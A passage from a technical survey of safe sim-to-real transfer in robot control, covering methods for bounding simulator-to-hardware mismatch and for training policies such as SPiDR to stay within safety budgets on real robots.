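All these methods need information about the target, and an error in that information can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the filter of Bousias and colleagues is set up for a 1 kg quadrotor, but a heavier battery brings the mass to 1.1 kg. At the thrust that would keep a 1 kg quadrotor hovering, it accelerates downwards at 0.89 m/s². If it is 2 m above the centre of a spherical obstacle, the barrier value falls 3.6 per second faster than the filter predicts.

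The margin can't compensate for this because it depends on $S$, which is zero at every quadrotor state, and the theorem allows no discrepancy where $S$ is zero. The designer would need to add a fixed margin, like the one for barriers under a disturbance, and would need a bound on the quadrotor model's error to calculate it.

The cascade theorem doesn't allow for the battery either, because it assumes that the same thrust and attitude have the same effect on both systems. But it requires less information about the attitude dynamics than a full model would contain. Engineers could estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by giving the attitude controller test commands while the quadrotor is tethered. Estimating $D$ is harder, since the policy's commands depend on how the target responds. Rabiei and colleagues note that they couldn't separate the effect of these commands from that of the low-level controller.

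The learned methods need only black-box access to the target system, which could in principle be the hardware but in practice has to be a simulator. The grid for the retrained pendulum barrier has about 617,000 points. To use the hardware, someone would have to set the real pendulum to the angle and speed at each point, including unsafe ones, and measure where it is a hundredth of a second later. The learned certificates therefore apply to a second simulator, which may also differ from the hardware.

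If the next states of the second simulator and the hardware are at most $w$ apart, the designer can add $w$ to the imitation error. With the repaired barrier requirement, the inverse-dynamics controller is safe on the hardware if

$$L_B\,(L_\dagger\,r+\mathcal E+w)\le\eta.$$

For instance, with $L_B=2$, $L_\dagger=4$, $r=\mathcal E=0.001$ and $\eta=0.02$, the hardware may differ from its simulator by up to 0.005 at each step. The neural networks can't supply $w$, because they have never received data from the hardware.

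## How can the mismatch between two systems be bounded?

Every guarantee so far contains a number for the mismatch, such as $w$ in the cost bounds or $\delta$ in the tubes. The designer can compute the source's next state for any state and action, but must run the target to learn its next state. Bounding the mismatch over infinitely many states and actions from a finite number of trials requires an extra assumption, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume.

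### Covering the states with samples

Let both systems be deterministic, with next states $f(s,a)$ on the target and $\hat f(s,a)$ on the source, and let $e(s,a)=\|f(s,a)-\hat f(s,a)\|$ be the mismatch. The designer measures $e$ at enough states and actions that every other pair lies within a distance $r$ of a measured one. If $e$ has Lipschitz constant $L_e$, then everywhere

$$e(s,a)\;\le\;\max_i e(s_i,a_i)+L_e\,r.$$

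Suppose a parked robot creeps along a sloping track 1 metre long. The designer measures the creep in the middle of each of ten 100 mm sections, so no place is more than 50 mm from a measurement. If the largest measured creep is 1 mm per step and the creep changes by at most 0.01 mm per step for each millimetre of track, then the creep is at most 1.5 mm per step anywhere on the track.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies this covering argument to learned models. In its one-dimensional example, the error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919 and the bound is 0.1859. The bound holds only in a region around the data, the "trusted domain", so the paper's planner keeps the robot inside it.

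The constant $L_e$ is hard to obtain. The sum of the two systems' own constants is always large enough, but it can be far too large, because two systems whose dynamics both change sharply with the state may still differ by the same amount everywhere. An estimate from the slopes between measurements may be too small.

The number of samples is a bigger obstacle. The table assumes that every coordinate of the state and action runs from 0 to 1.

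| Coordinates | Samples at ten per axis | Farthest distance to a sample | Samples that keep this distance at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 160,000 |
| 16 | $10^{16}$ | 0.20 | $4\times10^{25}$ |

For a quadrotor with twelve state coordinates and four rotor commands, testing every combination of ten values of each requires $10^{16}$ tests. At a thousand tests a second, this would take over 300,000 years.

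The designer needs far fewer samples if a few unknown parameters, such as mass and friction, determine the target's dynamics. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) estimates such parameters from real data and bounds the safety cost by the budget plus a Lipschitz constant times the expected estimation error. This approach works only if some choice of parameters reproduces the target's dynamics. For instance, a designer who weighs the braking robot would predict that it slows at 1.82 m/s², but it slows at 1.80 m/s² because its tyres also slip.

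### Why a single number wastes information

Suppose the lane robot's simulator is wrong by up to 10 mm per step on gravel but only 1 mm on asphalt. With a gain of 1, the tube is ten times as wide as the one-step error, so a designer who knows only the worst case must allow 100 mm on each side everywhere. With separate bounds, 10 mm is enough on asphalt once any error from the gravel has died out. The robot can then plan to pass through a gate with 50 mm of clearance, which the 100 mm margin would have ruled out.

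The expected-cost bound improves too, because it averages the mismatch over the policy's occupancy. If the robot spends 2% of its discounted time on gravel, the average mismatch is at most 1.18 mm instead of 10 mm. A bound that varies with the action can also help the controller choose actions that the simulator predicts well.

### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced simulation-gap functions to keep this information. A simulation-gap function $\gamma_i(x,u)$ bounds the mismatch in the $i$-th coordinate of the next state, given state $x$ and input $u$. They built it from a fixed list of basis functions, so the bound is needlessly large if those functions fit the true mismatch poorly. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the list with a neural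 network.

The source here is a set of equations $\hat f$, and a high-fidelity simulator $f$ stands in for the real robot. Sangeerth and Jagtap choose sample states $x_r$ that cover the state set to within $\epsilon_x$, and sample inputs $u_s$ that cover the input set to within $\epsilon_u$. They run both systems for one step from every pair and solve

$$\min_{\gamma_i,\,\eta_i}\ \eta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |f_i(x_r,u_s)-\hat f_i(x_r,u_s)|\le\gamma_i(x_r,u_s)\le\eta_i\ \text{ for all }r,s.$$

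The network has to lie above every measured mismatch and below an upper bound $\eta_i$. Training penalises violations of either inequality, and a semidefinite condition keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value $L_1$. A bisection then searches for the smallest workable $\eta_i$.

To cover the states and inputs between samples, the proof compares each pair with its nearest sample. The mismatch there may be smaller by up to $L_{2x}\epsilon_x+L_{2u}\epsilon_u$, where $L_{2x}$ and $L_{2u}$ are the mismatch's own Lipschitz constants, and the network's output may be larger by up to $L_1\sqrt{\epsilon_x^2+\epsilon_u^2}$. Hence, at every state and input,

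$$|f_i(x,u)-\hat f_i(x,u)|\;\le\;\gamma_i(x,u)+L_1\sqrt{\epsilon_x^2+\epsilon_u^2}+L_{2x}\epsilon_x+L_{2u}\epsilon_u.$$

The guarantee is deterministic if the constants are right, but Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate $L_{2x}$ and $L_{2u}$ from the data.

Their first test was a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it drive in any direction without turning. Its state was two position coordinates, and its inputs were two velocities. Even for this system, a square grid with $\epsilon_x=0.01$ and $\epsilon_u=0.014$ needs more than 450 million pairs. For the first coordinate, the optimisation gave a peak of $\eta_1=0.11$. The covering terms add about 0.20, of which 0.17 comes from allowing the network a Lipschitz constant of 10. The total bound is therefore up to 0.31 m, about as large as the robot's maximum movement of 0.3 m along either axis in one step.

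A constant function would have given a tighter bound than the network. The largest measured mismatch is at most 0.11, and a constant has $L_1=0$, so its total bound is about 0.13. This is below the network's bound everywhere, since the network's output is never negative. The optimisation objective doesn't penalise a constant either, because it minimises only the peak, and a constant has the lowest possible peak. A network would be worth its extra covering term only if the objective also lowered the average gap and the network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant.

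### Designing a controller with the gap

The designer treats the gap as a bounded disturbance. The controller has to work for every next state in

$$x^+\in\hat f(x,u)+[-\gamma(x,u),\,\gamma(x,u)],$$

where $\gamma$ now includes the covering terms. Any robust design method can use this description. Sangeerth and Jagtap use symbolic control, which divides the states into small cells. For each cell and input, the computer works out every cell the next state could be in and discards inputs that could lead to an unsafe one. It repeats this until nothing more needs discarding, and the remaining inputs form the controller.

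In the Gazebo simulator, the Mecanum robot hit an obstacle when its controller was designed without accounting for the gap. With a controller that accounted for the gap, the robot reached its target without a collision. Two other controllers were designed to keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. In the PyBullet simulator, the pendulum left this range under the controller designed without the gap and stayed inside it under the one designed with the gap.

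These tests support transferring a controller from equations to a better simulator. The designer still has to add a bound on the difference between that simulator and the hardware. Sangeerth and Jagtap list real-world data as future work.

### Gap functions for random simulators

High-fidelity simulators often add random sensor and motor errors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a wheeled TurtleBot 1,000 times from one starting state with a controller designed using the earlier deterministic gap, and the robot collided in 44 runs.

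Their new gap function bounds the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's *average* next state. At each sampled state and input, they run the simulator $\hat N$ times and average the results. The optimisation is as before, except that $\gamma_i$ must exceed each measured difference by a tolerance $\delta_1$, because the average of finitely many runs differs from the true mean. If the next state's variance is at most $M$, then by Chebyshev's inequality an average is off by more than $\delta_1$ with probability at most $M/(\delta_1^2\hat N)$. A second tolerance $\delta_2$ covers the same error in the comparison with nearby states, and the error exceeds it with probability at most $2M/(\delta_2^2\hat N)$. They went back to basis functions, so the optimisation takes only seconds.

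With the new gap, none of 1,000 TurtleBot runs collided. A pendulum's average trajectory also stayed in its safe set, whereas it left the set when the controller was based on the deterministic gap. The stated guarantees are 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

The simulation results are better evidence than these percentages. For the TurtleBot's position, the stated tolerances of 0.01 give a total guarantee of about 56%, while the printed 95.95% corresponds to tolerances of 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality also covers only one state-input pair at a time, but the optimisation needs the averages for all pairs to be accurate at once. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a sharper inequality would cover billions of pairs at a tolerance of 0.05, with the same 1,000 runs per pair.

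The printed gap is also too large for designing a controller. The TurtleBot can drive only 0.01 m per time step, but the gap allows its position to be off by 0.112 m per step along each axis. A disturbance of that size could push the robot into an obstacle whatever the controller did. Sangeerth and colleagues must therefore have computed the successful controller with a smaller gap or a longer time step.

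Even a correct bound on the average gives little information about individual runs. If half the runs hit a pillar on the left and half hit one on the right, the average trajectory passes safely between them. The designer also can't use the gap between means as the Wasserstein mismatch in the cost bounds, because it is never more than the Wasserstein distance and can be much less. For example, if a simulator moves the robot 100 mm to the left or right with equal probability and a model keeps it in place, the gap between their means is 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 100 mm.

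### A bound for most states

The scenario approach needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, because it requires the bound to hold only with high probability for randomly drawn states and actions. The designer draws $N$ pairs, measures the mismatch at each and takes the largest value, $\Lambda$. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all draws would exceed $\Lambda$, each sample had a chance of more than $\varepsilon$ of exposing a larger mismatch, and the probability that all $N$ samples missed one is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $N=600$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$ this is about 5%, so the designer can be 95% confident that $\Lambda$ covers at least 99.5% of further draws.

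Akella, Ubellacker and Ames applied this to hardware in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They compared small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory, with a simple model of driving forwards and turning. For each sample, they sent a robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its next state with the model's prediction. The largest of the first 600 errors was 0.198, in a norm that combines metres and radians. After 2,400 observations, this value was still above the 99.5th percentile of the errors. For a quadruped, 100 observations gave a bound that covers 97% of draws with 95% confidence. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) had already measured a gap between a walking robot and its simulator.

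Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to $\Lambda$ to the model and searched for controllers that navigated safely in simulation. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further tests on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped. With 95% confidence, these results rule out failure rates above about 7% on the Robotarium and 26% on the quadruped.

The mathematical guarantee covers only one step, so it is weaker than the results may suggest. Over the 200 steps of a test, a 0.5% chance per step adds up to 100%, even if the controller visits states and actions as often as the sampling did. Keeping the total at 5% would take about 12,000 samples. The simulated disturbances were also independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel. Over 100 steps, independent errors of up to 1 mm typically add up to about 6 mm, while tyres that always slip 1 mm in the same direction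 leave the robot 100 mm out of position.

Samples used to choose a controller can't also serve as independent tests of it. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) adds every failed test scenario to the training set, improves the policy and restarts verification from scratch. Its guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes the new tests.

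### Bounding a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction uses a random sample of mismatches between the two systems to bound the next one. If 101 mismatches come from the same distribution in random order, the last is equally likely to have any rank by size. It is therefore no larger than the 91st smallest of the first 100 with probability at least 90%.

The same argument works if each draw is a whole planning problem. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) take 100 random problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they execute ten plans that work on the source and record the largest distance between the planned and true trajectories. The conformal threshold $\hat q$ limits this distance on a new problem. The planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by $\hat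 q$. Any plan that solves this harder problem on the source solves the original one on the target with the chosen probability. The bound needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a separate allowance for each step.

They tested the method in simulation on a car that drives 5% to 20% slower than its model and on a quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. At a required probability of 90%, all the quadrotor plans succeeded, compared with about 55% of plans that ignored the mismatch. However, accounting for the mismatch means the planner more often finds no plan. For example, a 20% slowdown makes the car stop short by 20% of the planned distance from the start, so a plan that ends 15 units away stops 3 units early. To allow for this, the planner shrinks a goal of radius 5 to radius 2, even for shorter trips that need less margin.

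The 90% guarantee is an average over problems, so if one problem in ten has a narrow passage, the robot could fail in every narrow passage without violating it. The theorem also requires the worst deviation over all plans that work on the source, and ten plans may not include it. On hardware, calibration would take 1,000 runs with plans that ignore the mismatch, and many of those runs might fail.

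### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Fitting one to measurements of the target gives a predicted next state $\mu(x,u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$ for each coordinate. With a suitable factor $\beta$, the true value lies within $\beta\sigma(x,u)$ of the prediction at all states and inputs at once, with a stated probability. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses such intervals to define the set of dynamics that remain possible.

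The bound is tight near the data and widens away from it. Suppose that before any measurements the mismatch has a standard deviation of 10 mm and is strongly correlated only over distances up to about 100 mm. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation is 1 mm at a distance of 10 mm, 8 mm at 100 mm and 9.9 mm at 200 mm. (These values are for a squared-exponential kernel, the function that sets the correlation, with a length scale of 100 mm.)

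The factor $\beta$ depends on assumptions about the unknown function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes two options. One is to assume a limit on the function's norm in the kernel's function space, which measures both its size and roughness. The other is to assume that the function is a sample from the Gaussian process and has a known Lipschitz constant. The measurements can't confirm either assumption. If the floor has a kerb between two measured points, a smooth kernel may give a narrow interval that doesn't contain the true next state.

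When the assumptions hold, the same data can supply the constant that the covering argument needs. The derivative of a Gaussian process with a smooth enough kernel is also a Gaussian process, and *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) uses this to bound how fast the model error can change. The formula for $\beta$ also affects the controller. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared three error bounds in a safe-control benchmark with one state variable, and the controller using a bound from 2013 succeeded least often.

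### A new policy goes somewhere else

Scenario and conformal bounds hold for the distribution that supplied the samples, but changing the policy changes which states the robot visits. If the new policy visits no region more than $\kappa$ times as often as the sampling did, a bound that fails for 0.5% of samples fails for at most $0.5\kappa$% of the policy's visits. With $\kappa=50$, that is 25%. If the policy enters a region that was never sampled, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

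Training makes this worse because it favours policies that exploit the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to repeat. In their experiments, collecting new data from the states that the worst-case policies visit reduced prediction error in policy-relevant regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

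*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the problem as a covariate shift, in which the policy changes which states occur but not the distribution of errors at a given state. It therefore divides the states into regions and computes a separate bound for each, with an allowance for shifts within the region. Smaller regions reduce these shifts but leave fewer samples in each region.

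Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, instead weight the samples by their distance from the new state and action. A sample at distance $d$ gets a weight of $\rho^d$, with $\rho$ at most 1. They give the unknown error at the new point a weight of 1 and treat it as infinite, so a 90% bound is finite only if the samples' weights add up to at least 9. With $\rho=0.5$, a hundred samples at distance 3 have a total weight of 12.5, which is enough. At distance 5, their total weight is only 3.1 and the bound is infinite, which is appropriate because there is little relevant data.

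A learned model of the error's size and direction then turns the threshold into an ellipsoid that varies with the state and action. This lets the planner prefer regions where the dynamics model is accurate. The method improved safety over fixed bounds in simulations of a car and a quadcopter. But the stated coverage still falls by an amount that depends on how much the error distributions differ, and the designer doesn't know that difference.

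*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such corrections are hard to compute when the state has many coordinates. It lets the designer set the density ratio, so that the new policy can depart from the old one only by a limited factor. A covering bound needs no correction within the region it covers, but it requires an enormous number of samples.

The designer can also update the bound while the robot runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) keeps a running conformal bound $\Gamma_t$ on the prediction error and allows an action only if the predicted safety margin exceeds $2L_\nu\Gamma_t$, where $L_\nu$ is the margin's Lipschitz constant. If the margin is the distance to an obstacle, an error bound of 5 mm requires more than 10 mm of predicted clearance. According to *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe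 Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), earlier online methods of this kind covered only one step or instant at a time, and the paper extends this to several steps. Any online bound starts with little or no data from the target, so it can't by itself make the first moments of a zero-shot transfer safe.

### Systems without an obvious distance

Software agents that call tools and web services have the same problem, but their states are mostly text, and there is no obviously right way to measure the distance between two texts. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) lists timeouts, partial failures and incomplete responses as differences between training and deployment, and proposes injecting them into tests at adjustable rates. Total variation distance can describe such differences without a distance between states. If a tool times out in 2% of real calls but never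 in training, and otherwise behaves identically, the mismatch is 0.02 per call. Over 20 calls, the finite-horizon bound allows the probability of a violation to rise by up to 33 percentage points. The designer can measure the timeout rate from logs, but has to assume that the logs contain every kind of response that matters.

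## How are policies trained to stay safe on a system they have not met?

A designer with a bound on the mismatch can use it to check a finished policy. But a policy that only just meets its safety limit in simulation will fail the check, because it has no margin for the mismatch. Accounting for the mismatch during training is better, because it rules out high-reward policies that would be unsafe on a slightly different system.

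### Planning for the worst system in a set

Robust constrained optimisation starts from a set $\mathcal U$ of dynamics that the target might have. Among the policies that stay within the budget on every system in the set, it looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U}J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal U}C_p(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward. If the target is in $\mathcal U$, every policy that meets the constraint is safe there, and the designer needs no Lipschitz constant.

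This can succeed where the general bounds fail. Let $\mathcal U$ contain every floor on which the parked robot creeps towards the wall by at most 1 mm per step. The uniform bound adds 4.5 to the robot's cost wherever it parks, so with a budget of 1 it rules out every parking place. A direct calculation of the worst case gives 3.95 for a robot parked 20 mm from the wall. Each extra millimetre delays the creep by one step and so lowers this cost by 10%. At 34 mm the worst-case cost is 0.90, which is within the budget. (The robot still reaches the wall eventually, but discounting makes that cheap.)

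The problem is hard to solve because the worst system for reward may not be the worst for safety. Suppose a policy drives a cart on a floor that may be rough or slippery. On the rough floor the cart is slow, so it earns a reward of 6 and has no safety cost. On the slippery floor it earns 10 but slides into obstacles at a cost of 4, so the policy is unsafe if the safety budget is 3.

A common training method would miss the collisions on the slippery floor. It maximises $J-\beta(C-d)$, where the weight $\beta$ rises while the cost $C$ is over the budget $d$ and falls otherwise. Suppose an adversary chooses the floor with the lowest combined score. At $\beta=0.5$ the score is 7.5 on the rough floor and 9.5 on the slippery one, so the adversary chooses the rough floor. The cost there is 0, so $\beta$ falls further and the collisions never influence training. The method needs a separate adversary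 for the safety cost.

As and colleagues describe two algorithms from 2024 that come with proofs for this problem. Zhang and colleagues formulated it as a game and proved convergence to a safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues used the epigraph form, which sets a target $b$ for the worst-case reward and looks for a policy that minimises the larger of the reward shortfall, $b-\min_pJ_p$, and the cost excess, $\max_pC_p-d$. If neither is positive, the policy is safe and reaches the target, so the designer can try a larger $b$. Each policy update addresses whichever of the two is larger.

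Other researchers wanted methods that work with neural networks on larger problems. RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, replaces the worst case with a coherent risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. For example, suppose nine of ten possible systems lead to a future cost of 2 and the tenth leads to 12. The average is 3, the worst case is 12, and one such measure, the average of the worst fifth, is 7. RAMU performed well on benchmarks but has no formal safety guarantee. Sun and colleagues extended constrained policy optimisation, which keeps each policy update small enough for a bound on the change in cost to hold. Their version allows for model mismatch and has guarantees on safety and reward.

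As with a requirement to be safe in every simulator, the guarantee doesn't cover a target outside the set.

### Charging the policy for mismatch

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", avoids the adversary. It keeps ordinary domain randomisation and changes only the safety cost. Both terms of the central bound are averages over the same simulated runs, so the designer can charge the policy for the mismatch one step at a time:

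$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L_C\,\max_{\xi}W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a).$$

Here $\xi$ stands for a simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost value. By the safety theorem of As and colleagues, a policy meets the budget $d$ on the target if its expected discounted total of $\tilde c$ in simulation is at most $d$. The theorem follows directly from the bound.

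The published penalty has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound includes this factor because its occupancy sums to 1, but a discounted total over the whole run already accounts for it. The published penalty is still safe, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 times larger than necessary. In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty above adds 0.45 to the cost of each action, which puts the cautious action exactly on the budget of 4.95. The published penalty adds 4.5 and rules out both actions.

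A penalty that depends on the state and action has an advantage over a lower budget, which requires the same caution everywhere. As and colleagues lowered the simulation budget for their race car to 7.5 and then to 0. The cost on the real car fell but stayed over the limit. With a budget of 0, the optimiser also failed to find a policy that met the constraint in simulation.

### Replacing the mismatch with a variance

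Nobody can compute the penalty before running the target, because it contains $p^\star$. SPiDR therefore replaces it with a quantity that the simulators can supply. It sends the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different parameters, collects their next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and adds up the variances of the coordinates:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}).$$

The cost used in training is $c(s,a)+\lambda v(s,a)$, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. The algorithm works as follows:

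1. Draw many sets of physical parameters and run the policy in all the corresponding simulators in parallel.
2. At every step of every run, send the current state and action to $n$ further simulators and record their next states.
3. Multiply the variance of these next states by $\lambda$ and add the result to the safety cost.
4. Discard the $n$ predictions and continue the run in its own simulator.
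5. Improve the policy with any method for constrained problems, and repeat.

One such method is CRPO, which As and colleagues used in most of their simulations. It estimates the policy's cost before each update. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the update lowers the cost. Otherwise, it raises the reward.

The braking robot shows how the penalty changes behaviour. Suppose the simulators give the robot masses between 0.9 and 1.1 kg. While the robot coasts, all the simulators predict the same next state, so there is no penalty. When it brakes with 2 newtons from 1 m/s, they predict speeds between 0.78 and 0.82 m/s a tenth of a second later. This spread is proportional to the force, so the variance in speed is proportional to the square of the force. Braking with 1 newton takes twice as long but has a quarter of the variance per step, which halves the total penalty before discounting. Training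 therefore favours braking earlier and more gently.

### What the variance can't detect

If the robot is parked 20 mm from the wall on a slightly sloping floor, every simulator predicts that it stays there, because the simulators differ in mass but all have level floors. The variance is therefore 0, and so is the penalty for any $\lambda$. On the real floor, the robot creeps into the wall and incurs a cost of 3.95, almost four times its budget. Comparing the simulators cannot reveal this error because they all share it.

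The variance also mixes disagreement between simulators with ordinary randomness. In the three-state example, all the simulators agree on the probabilities, but the next state is random. For large $n$, the variance in the starting state is about 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so the safer action gets the larger penalty. A weight of $\lambda=1.8$ happens to produce the right margin of 0.45. At $\lambda=1$, training converges to a policy that picks the bold action 45% of the time and has a cost of 5.15 on the target, over the budget of 4.95. Above 1.8, no policy meets the constraint. The designer would need to know the mismatch to pick 1.8 in advance.

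As and colleagues do prove a connection between variance and mismatch. For each state and action, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)\ \le\ C_1v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target, and of every simulator, from the average simulator. The $\varepsilon$ term is called irreducible model mismatch. The algorithm's penalty includes only the variance, not the remaining terms.

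Those terms can be large. The theorem assumes a minimum spread in the simulators' predictions, which the parked robot violates. Suppose we satisfy that assumption by adding positional noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm to the real robot and all the simulators. The steady creep of 1 mm then gives $\varepsilon=0.02$. On a 1-metre track, the proof's constants turn this into an allowance of about 27 mm per step, for a true mismatch of 1 mm. The variance is the same whether or not the floor slopes.

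The terms with $n$ allow for the chance that a small sample of simulators is unrepresentative. At 95% confidence, even with 128 simulators and only three possible states, they add up to more than the largest distance between any two states, which no mismatch can exceed, so the inequality rules nothing out. It also becomes looser as the number of states grows. The theorem gives a reason to expect variance and mismatch to be related, but it doesn't certify a policy trained with $\lambda v$.

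A designer can fix this with a separate bound $w$ on the error that all the simulators share. Each simulator's mismatch with the target is then at most $w$ plus the largest distance from that simulator to any other in the range. The theorem holds again if the penalty is $\gamma L_C$ times this sum, provided that the designer computes the distances between simulators instead of substituting their variance.

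### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR between simulators, on six tasks. In most tasks, the test system differed from the training simulators in a parameter that training had held fixed. For example, a two-legged walker trained with varying motor strength and then had to walk with a torso of a different length. A simulated race car trained on a simple model of steering, and the test model added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks, while training on one simulator and plain domain randomisation both failed on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four standard locomotion and balancing tasks but exceeded the budget on the race car.

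These results look surprising after the example of the sloping floor, because the simulators shared errors here too. A further experiment by As and colleagues suggests an explanation. They mapped the variance for a cart that balances a pole. It grew with the force on the cart and, whenever there was a force, peaked with the pole near upright, where any small disturbance can tip it over. States that are sensitive to motor strength are often sensitive to other errors too, so the variance can steer a policy away from fragile states even when it comes from the wrong parameter. The variance misses the parked robot because that robot isn't fragile in this sense.

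They then transferred policies to two real robots. The race car had to reach a goal past three obstacles. It incurred a cost based on its kinetic energy when it was inside an obstacle's boundary, and a cost of 1 for each step outside the arena. The Unitree Go1 had to follow random commands for speed and turning. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint angles can make its legs collide.

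The evaluation used five trials for the car and ten for the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots, unlike plain domain randomisation. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the faster policies from domain randomisation often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. Retraining with PPO, a different learning algorithm, gave the same pattern of safety results on the Go1.

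Five or ten trials can reveal a large excess in average cost, as they did for domain randomisation, but they give much weaker evidence about rare events. If a car crashes in one run out of ten on average, five trials will contain no crash 59% of the time.

RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is weak evidence about the value of robust optimisation, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of domain randomisation caused most of the falls. They note that RAMU and domain randomisation could be combined, but did not try it.

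Two easier options are to widen the range of simulators and to use more of them in each variance estimate. When As and colleagues widened the simulated car's throttle parameter range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, plain domain randomisation still violated the constraint. They also varied the number of simulators per estimate, $n$, from 1, which gives no variance and hence no penalty, to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. From $n=8$ upwards, the policies met the safety constraint on all three tasks, and reward barely changed. Training took only slightly longer up to $n=32$. More simulators make the variance estimate less noisy, but they can't expose an error that all of them share.

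### How the penalty weight was chosen

The claim of zero-shot safety depends on how $\lambda$ is chosen. As and colleagues first measure the typical size of $v$ in simulation, then choose a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the safety cost. These steps use no data from the target, but they don't measure the mismatch either. Finally, they test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest $\lambda$ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget.

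For the race car, As and colleagues report results at weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and they highlight 45 as both safe and effective. The first policy to run on the car was therefore more cautious than the one at 45. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial weight is large enough, and that later tests only improve performance. This describes the procedure fairly, but nothing in the procedure proves that the initial weight is large enough. For that, they suggest relying on prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is.

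The final policy's safety is less clearly zero-shot, because its weight was chosen using tests on the robot. Its measured cost may also be too low, because if several weights give costs close to the limit, the lowest weight that passes may have passed partly by luck.

### Training with disturbed actions

Another way to prepare a policy for unknown dynamics is to disturb its actions during training. The braking robot, with its heavier battery and slipping tyres, responds to a command of 2 newtons as the simulated robot would respond to 1.8. A policy that has learned to stop safely when its brakes lose 10% of their force can therefore handle this mismatch. That training doesn't prepare it for a crosswind, because no change in braking force pushes a robot sideways.

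Zubia and colleagues apply this idea to a method with two policies, a guide and a student. The guide learns to move safely in the source environment before anyone has specified the task. The student then learns the task on the target, where collisions matter, and uses the guide for protection. Yang, Simão and colleagues developed the original method in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for targets with the same safety-relevant dynamics as the source. On those targets, it prevented almost all safety violations.

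A guide with no task could satisfy its safety constraint by standing still, so it earns a reward for the distance it covers at each step. Zubia and colleagues add one of three disturbances to its training:

- **Random action noise** mixes each action with a random one. A weight $\alpha$ sets the share of the random action.
- **Adversarial perturbation** mixes each action with that of a second policy, which learns to cause as much safety cost as possible.
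- **Entropy maximisation** rewards the guide for choosing its actions more randomly.

On the target, the student chooses the actions until a safety cost occurs, and then the guide controls the rest of the run. The student also earns a reward for imitating the guide. The weight on this reward grows while the student is unsafe and shrinks as it becomes safe.

Zubia and colleagues prove that there is a radius $\delta$ such that any guide that is safe on every system within $\delta$ of the source is also safe on every possible target. They assume that the possible target dynamics form a bounded set, that the target's budget is at least as large as the source's, and that dropping task information such as the goal's position doesn't affect safety.

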